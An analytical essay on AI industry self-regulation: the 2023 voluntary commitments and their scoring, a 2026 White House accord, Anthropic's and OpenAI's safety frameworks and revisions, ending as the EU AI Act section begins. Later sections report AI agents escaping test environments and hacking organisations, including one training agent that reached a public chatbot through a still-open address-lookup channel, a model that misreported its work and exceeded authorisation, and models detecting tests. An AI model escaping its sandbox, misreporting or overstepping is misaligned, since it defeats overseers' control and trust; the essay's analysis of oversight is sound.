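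Biden's officials presented the pledge as a first step. They were already drafting an executive order and said they would pursue bipartisan legislation. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

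President Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, but Congress did not follow it with a comprehensive statute. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the 2023 voluntary commitments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody formally withdrew the commitments.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues checked how far the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's wording. A company earned a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the wording required. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's vagueness, since nobody had defined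 what would count as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy".

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Those six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of the leading developers. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

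| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | 92% | Companies that made no images or audio passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do; five published safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources |
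| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government |
| Testing before release | 35% | Seven companies documented internal tests; only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the part about helping citizens understand the technology |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
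| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the study's abstract gives 17% and its tables give 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the tables. Protecting weights is the weakest area on either figure. It's also the area where companies have the best reason to keep quiet, because details of how they guard the weights would help someone trying to steal them.

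A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories. For example, companies that mostly don't develop models have few weights to protect.

High scores also have limits, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point on protecting children for its work with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers were stricter about companies' own claims. Salesforce got no point for citing its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, because it didn't specify that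 the programme covered its AI systems.

It is hard to tell whether the pledge changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody scored them before they signed and the study has no comparison group of companies that stayed out. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. All sixteen companies described their models' capabilities, but a company trying to sell a model would do that without a pledge.

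### The accord of September 2026

By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the leading firms to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also called for letting safety measures catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had played down the danger and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

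Zuckerberg and Huang organised the joint response. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. In NDTV's retelling, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and the two discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the major companies could all accept, and later sent a draft to other executives, whom Huang helped to recruit.

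Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. All five frontier developers therefore signed, including xAI, which never joined the 2023 pledge. Three of the seven original signatories of that pledge, Inflection, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord, although Microsoft and Amazon were at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

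The one-page document describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. It must also make sure that its models don't hack into systems by accident. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets faults fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and oversees the fixes.

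Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The accord's one sentence on legislation is noncommittal: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies grading only their own. The text he signed calls for an independent auditor rather than a competitor, though competitors will help decide what the auditor looks for. Amodei told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

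The signatories and the administration already disagreed about whether the accord was a first step or completed the job. Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interpreted his statement as treating the job as done.

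### From signature to deadlines

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would supervise the enterprise and said he would name an overseer within days. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The group formally adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027.

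Nobody has explained what the Force can do if a company ignores the accord. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said it was unknown what authority Clayton would have, including whether he would set safety standards or review advanced models. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* observed that, as of the Force's launch, nothing published gave it a part in enforcing the accord.

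The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the Force and the six companies met and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

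In early December, the companies had still only promised to hire auditors. They must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need to develop auditing standards, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). A company may therefore pay an auditor to apply a standard that its own trade association wrote. None of the published commitments requires a company to release the auditor's findings, which was the main flaw Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 pledge.

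### What each side gained

Biden got quick action on a technology that Congress had barely begun to consider. He could also present the commitments to other governments. His officials had consulted twenty of them about the commitments and wanted their support for similar work by the G7 and an AI safety summit in Britain. The companies got a presidential event and an early say in what responsible development meant. They had to do little in return, since a company that already tested its models only had to keep doing so.

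In 2026, by contrast, the agents' attacks had alarmed the public, and data centres' demands on electricity, water and land had become an issue in midterm campaigns. The accord let Trump respond five weeks before the elections without limiting an industry he wanted to grow. He said the executives also agreed at the same meeting to help communities that host data centres, for instance by supporting local schools.

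In return, the companies won the president's public approval of "self-policing". The companies again had to make only a modest effort because, as the Associated Press noted, they were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. The external audit is the most demanding item, and Illinois will require one by law from 2028 anyway.

The six didn't gain equally. The accord makes each company responsible for the safety of its own models, as Zuckerberg and Huang had argued it should. A slowdown would also leave Nvidia with unsold chips. Amodei had wanted the leading developers to slow down together, but the accord sets no limit on development and includes only one sentence about possible future laws. Refusing to sign, however, would have left Anthropic as the only frontier developer outside the agreement.

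### How credible was the threat of law?

In July 2023, AI companies faced a real threat of regulation, mostly from the president. A statute was a more distant prospect, but Biden could issue an executive order without Congress, and he did so 101 days after the first companies signed the pledge. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government.

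The companies probably knew the order was coming, since the White House announced it and the commitments on the same day. If they hoped the commitments would prevent the order, they failed. The 2023 pledge required little of the companies, which is consistent with the theory that companies regulate themselves to forestall government rules, since a stricter pledge wouldn't have stopped the order either. It is equally consistent with the companies simply wanting good relations with the people drafting the order.

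A better test would be to score the same companies on the same 30 indicators today, to see whether they relaxed once the threat had gone. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, so their scores describe the companies' conduct while the order was still in force. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

In 2026 a federal law looked unlikely in the short run. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology and rejected calls for guardrails. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Trump's legislative proposals, published in March, began with stopping the states from regulating AI (Kim, 2026, *The White House has a plan for AI regulation*).

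The longer-term outlook was less certain. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft federal AI bill in June. That same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent state laws into national law (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Public pressure was growing, the elections could change who controlled Congress, and the next president might not share Trump's views. The accord is vague and requires little of the companies, which fits a threat of regulation that is weak now but could grow.

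The conversation at the state dinner is the best evidence of a motive to avoid regulation. Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord, had just discussed concerns about regulation with the man who largely decides which bills reach the House floor. But the account comes from an unnamed source, and nobody has reported that Zuckerberg offered the accord as a reason not to legislate. Some industry leaders had also asked Washington for federal regulation in the weeks before, which is hard to explain if they were all trying to avoid it.

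Trump, on the other hand, did use the accord that way. After the lunch he told reporters that the developers agreed on self-regulation and that "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI. This resembles Lyon's model, in which governments use voluntary agreements, a weak tool, when politics has ruled out a stronger one. In 2026 the president himself had ruled it out. Since he was never going to sign a law, the accord may have done more to protect him from demands for one than to protect the companies.

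By Carpenter and Moss's test, the accord is a case of capture if something the industry did moved policy away from the public interest and towards the industry. Policy did move somewhat. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for government officials to examine frontier models before release. In September he endorsed checks by the companies themselves and auditors of their choosing, which the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as apparently going in the opposite direction from the June order. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text. But Trump had opposed regulation before that, so the draft may have given him the wording for a policy he already had.

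### Responsible Care and promises without penalties

Chemical companies tried something similar in the late 1980s. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbouring communities. In its early years the programme had no independent certification and no explicit penalties for members who fell short.

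Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used about ten years of federal data on toxic releases, weighted each chemical by its harmfulness, and compared each plant with others of its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

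This result may not apply to AI. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, while the accord has six, which can watch each other much more easily. Frontier Model Forum members also had the highest scores on the 2023 commitments, the opposite of the pattern among chemical companies. However, Wang and colleagues compared signatories only with other signatories.

But the two studies also rest on very different evidence. King and Lenox could identify the laggards in Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, because a 1986 federal law required plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined. Wang and colleagues had only what the companies chose to publish. American AI developers had no equivalent binding duty to disclose until the first state laws took effect in 2026.

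### Pledges as drafts of later law

Defenders of such pledges can reply that they shouldn't be judged only by how well companies keep them, because a pledge can become the text of a law. The 2023 case gives this some support. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) stated that the executive order "built on the voluntary commitments". Companies promised safety testing in July, and by the end of October developers of the largest models had a duty to report their test results. Companies that have publicly agreed to a practice can't easily tell legislators that it is impossible.

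The same case shows that this route is fragile, since the next president cancelled the order in a day, leaving only the promises in place. Turning the promises into law would also have required a lot of rewriting. Two researchers who had developed detailed criteria still disagreed on a quarter of the answers, and a court would presumably have had as much trouble deciding whether a company had "empowered" its trust and safety team.

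The 2026 accord would be more useful to legislators than the 2023 pledge, because an audit and a board committee are easier to verify than a commitment to advance privacy. Clayton has said his group will consider what Congress could do, and he pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. If Congress takes up the accord, it will start from a draft by the head of one of the companies being regulated. That draft includes no penalties, public reporting or role for a government inspector. Legislators could add all three, and the six companies' response would be much better evidence of their motives than their signatures are.

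## Company safety frameworks and their revisions

Joint pledges tend to be short and general because they have to suit every company that signs them. The safety frameworks that developers publish individually are far more detailed. Companies have revised these frameworks repeatedly, so readers can compare versions to see which promises the companies strengthened or weakened and what reasons they gave.

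Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises it as limiting the development and release of models according to their level of risk. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic.

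### One threshold, step by step

A framework consists mainly of if-then rules that tie a dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The most developed example covers help with biological weapons.

The developer first defines the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets it at the point where a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. A higher threshold covers new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds.

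Staff then test the model, which has turned out to be harder than the companies expected. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing a test doesn't show that a novice could build a weapon. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

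In May 2025, Anthropic for the first time applied safeguards to a model without knowing whether it had reached the capability threshold that requires them. The safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"), include classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Trusted users such as biologists can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it has tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal.

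Anthropic's experts then draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

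Finally, Anthropic publishes the report, which it does every three to six months. It may remove trade secrets and information that could help an attacker, but it must disclose that it made each cut.

### How the frameworks differ

OpenAI's framework has the same parts, organized around two levels of capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as one that could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability as one that could create new ways.

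| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| When safeguards must be in place | ASL-3 protections apply continuously; at higher levels, most of the demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry | Before release at High; during development as well at Critical |
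| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Effect of competitors' conduct | Anthropic promises more if competitors are careful or far behind | OpenAI may require less if a competitor is careless |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 2024 and works similarly, with thresholds called critical capability levels. In 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI moved the related risk of persuasion from its framework to its usage rules. Google DeepMind also warned that year that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. So all three companies have made some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

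### Which promises changed

| Revision | Tightened | Loosened | Reason given for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Dropped fixed tests; lengthened the testing interval from three months to six | Tests go out of date quickly, and the short interval led to rushed work |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Capabilities don't fall into neat levels |
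| OpenAI, April 2025 | Separate reports on whether safeguards work | Allowed itself to adjust if a rival releases a dangerous model | The behaviour of other developers may change the risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | – | Protection against theft need no longer stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users was the likelier danger |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk Reports; a public list of safety goals | Dropped the commitment to pause | One company can't control the risk alone |
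| Anthropic, April 2026 | The Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | – | – |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must disclose that it has cut material from a report | At least 200 employees see the full report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some of the material is highly sensitive |

Most of these reasons are sensible individually, but Anthropic made two of the changes just as the old wording was about to become a burden. In one of them, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, in the same month it first applied the standard.

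The other case concerns automated research. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would reach by compressing two years of AI progress into one year. The change removed a requirement that Anthropic might soon have had to meet, but much of the work remained. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every significantly stronger model, and it published one on 10 February.

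### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy attracted attention mainly because it promised to pause training if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 wording, which said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

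Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace through the footnotes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

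In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise itself. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped that other companies and governments would act when a model crossed a threshold, but they had not, because nobody could say for certain whether a model had crossed one. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no single company could put in place some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels. The research organisation RAND had described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

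Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because careless developers would then set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold have a strong motive not to declare it if doing so means halting the business.

Anthropic replaced the pause with narrower commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it has matched them. At any level of capability, if a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar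 cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor, where Anthropic would lose most by stopping. That is arguably also the case people had in mind when they praised the original promise. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so. Williams and Freund describe the overall change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, but now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it is well ahead.

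People who followed the policy closely disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter insisted that Anthropic employees had never told him the promise depended on what other companies did. Williams and Freund think that the exception made the promise conditional in principle, but that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought it was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company had replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable, but credited it for saying so openly before breaking any commitments.

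Williams and Freund are mildly in favour of the revision. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would evade when the time came. They also argue that if no company can realistically be careful on its own, Anthropic should be campaigning for binding rules harder than it does.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 clause works in the opposite direction from Anthropic's new commitments. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective, presumably compared with the rival's.

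The reasoning behind the clause is that once a dangerous system is available, keeping a similar one off the market protects few people. This is sometimes true, since a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. But every developer can make the same argument about its own model, and several models that each add a little risk can together add a lot, for instance if each has different weaknesses.

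Suppose three developers have safeguards that an outsider would rate at 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. If the third releases a dangerous model, a clause like OpenAI's could let the other two lower their safeguards to just above 3. The least careful company would then set the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

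The public announcement is the most useful safeguard because outsiders can see whether it has happened. When OpenAI faced a hard decision in 2026, it added requirements.

### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company stopped employees from using an internal model built for long tasks, because the model had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and on 7 August OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical capability in cyberattacks.

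OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was about to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its own framework already required safeguards during development at the Critical level, so these steps partly fulfilled an existing commitment.

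The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no live internet access, was trying to identify the writer of a blog post. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses still had outside access, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It tested the channel by asking about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

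OpenAI abandoned that model's training run and then halted all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. It could do more demanding work without help than earlier models, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went beyond what they had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual conference for software developers,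 where it has often launched models and where it competes with Anthropic for customers, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*.

OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three risks, and neither dishonesty nor acting outside the permitted scope is among them, so it isn't obvious that the framework required the company to withhold the model.

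OpenAI's most lasting change is that it now asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved Astra, called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that the company couldn't yet make them as rigorous as those industries do. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review each time a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*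 (2026).

A safety case is sound only if its assumptions hold. OpenAI already had a safety case for the training run that went wrong in September, which relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded.

### Can cheap talk explain it?

Economists call a promise cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and nobody can enforce it. Much of the frameworks' content fits that description, including Anthropic's safety goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. OpenAI's pauses do not, because idle computing capacity is expensive. The company expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1.5 billion over 11 days, the length of the September pause. The pause idled only part of that compute, and some of the chips could do other work in the meantime. But if a tenth of the $1.5 billion was wasted,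 the pause cost $150 million, fifty times the largest fine in New York's AI law.

A company can have selfish reasons for costly restraint, though, such as liability. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems and an Australian health database. Another escape after those break-ins would have looked negligent, and the victims of a break-in hold some of the evidence, unlike most people who try to sue an AI company. This could explain why OpenAI stopped training until it had fixed the gap. It explains the decision to shelve Astra less well, since a company can limit what a released model can access.

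Customers are the more likely reason OpenAI withheld Astra. A business won't want an agent that misreports its work and uses outside services without permission, so the decision may have been ordinary quality control. Jain described a trade-off between a model that oversteps and one that gives up at the first obstacle. OpenAI also said it would concentrate on later models, which it expected to be more capable, so it mainly lost time by withholding Astra.

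Staff could also influence these frameworks, because researchers who can build frontier models are scarce and can easily leave. But the evidence for this is indirect, and OpenAI doesn't mention pressure from employees in any of its public explanations.

The timing is consistent with a concern for reputation. News of the training pause, the decision on Astra and the safety-case guidelines appeared in the three days before OpenAI signed the White House accord. By late September OpenAI was also calling for the whole industry to slow down, and such a call is more credible from a company that has already slowed down itself. However, OpenAI had been tightening its controls since July, before anyone had proposed the accord, and it insisted in August that the changes weren't simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

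The remaining possibility is that OpenAI's managers were worried. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they have since used the pause to argue for common standards, saying they had to make a costly choice without knowing whether other developers were being as careful. A worried company would say this if it feared falling behind, but so would a company that had already paid for new safeguards and wanted its rivals to pay too.

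Self-interest alone could therefore explain each act of restraint, but no single selfish motive explains all of them. The restraint was also limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but that neither was stopping.

The companies' written promises were a poor guide to which of them would pause. OpenAI paused, while Anthropic, which had once promised to do so, argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. That argument is hard to accept in full, because Claude also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. According to InfoCom, Anthropic later delayed the early training of new models by six weeks and said that the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident.

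### Who checks the developers

The main criticism of safety frameworks is that the same company defines the danger, measures it and judges the result. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will effectively be evaluating itself, since it sets its goals, assesses its progress and chooses what to cut from its reports.

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted several lapses: it had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy specified. Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk, which may well be right. It then relaxed the deadline and the margin. An outside regulator might have done the same, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide.

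Anthropic replies that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing work like this, and describes its attempts at outside review as an experiment. A full review is compulsory if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic's cuts leave readers unable to judge the report's conclusions, but Anthropic decides whether the model qualifies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, which may be private or cover only part of a report. A reviewer's organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic or depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for its revenue. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

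Public bodies are only partly ready to take over. CAISI still needs the developers' agreement to get access to models, while the EU's AI Office can demand access but lacks staff and methods. The lack of methods affects the developers too. If nobody has a reliable test for whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, Anthropic and OpenAI don't have one either, and their access to the model is a weaker reason to defer to their judgement than it seems.

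Access may also become less valuable. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works well for simple systems whose secrets are merely commercial, such as software that predicts reoffending. Recent frontier models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so an inspector with every file could still reach the wrong conclusion. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six cases. If it is right, outside inspectors will need to develop their own tests as well as read the developers' results.

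Developers that write rules only because nobody else can should be glad to hand over the job. Anthropic says it would be, and its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could do more to make this happen, for example by committing to work with new review organisations so that these organisations have a customer. OpenAI's checks are still mostly internal. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

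### What is still voluntary

Large developers can no longer freely choose whether to publish a framework. California requires one, New York and Illinois soon will, and the EU's code of practice makes one part of the usual way to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had hoped its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones and eventually inform legislation. It counts these laws as a success, which suggests it was not trying to forestall regulation.

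Anthropic and OpenAI have both put their legal duties in documents separate from their older policies, which remain voluntary. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under the Californian and European rules. Anthropic's voluntary policy defines catastrophic risk differently from California's statute.

Splitting the documents is practical because a company can revise its plans without rewriting a legal filing. It also gives the company a reason to keep the legal document modest, since a regulator can hold it to what it writes there, while an ambitious promise in the voluntary policy mostly risks its reputation. California's law didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect, because the law largely leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.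 OpenAI's requirement for a safety case before training goes beyond anything in the three state laws, and OpenAI could withdraw it just as freely.

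## The European Union's AI Act: lobbying the law, then writing its detail

The EU's AI Act is a law with fines, unlike the companies' pledges and safety frameworks. The largest technology companies failed to keep general-purpose models out of the Act, then turned to the details it left open.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted uses of AI by risk. A tool for screening job applicants, for example, counted as "high-risk", so its maker would have to document it, check its training data and provide for human oversight. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models. According to meeting minutes described in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, this was because the Commission saw itself as regulating only high-risk uses. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of member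 states, proposed adding rules for these models.

### What the developers asked for

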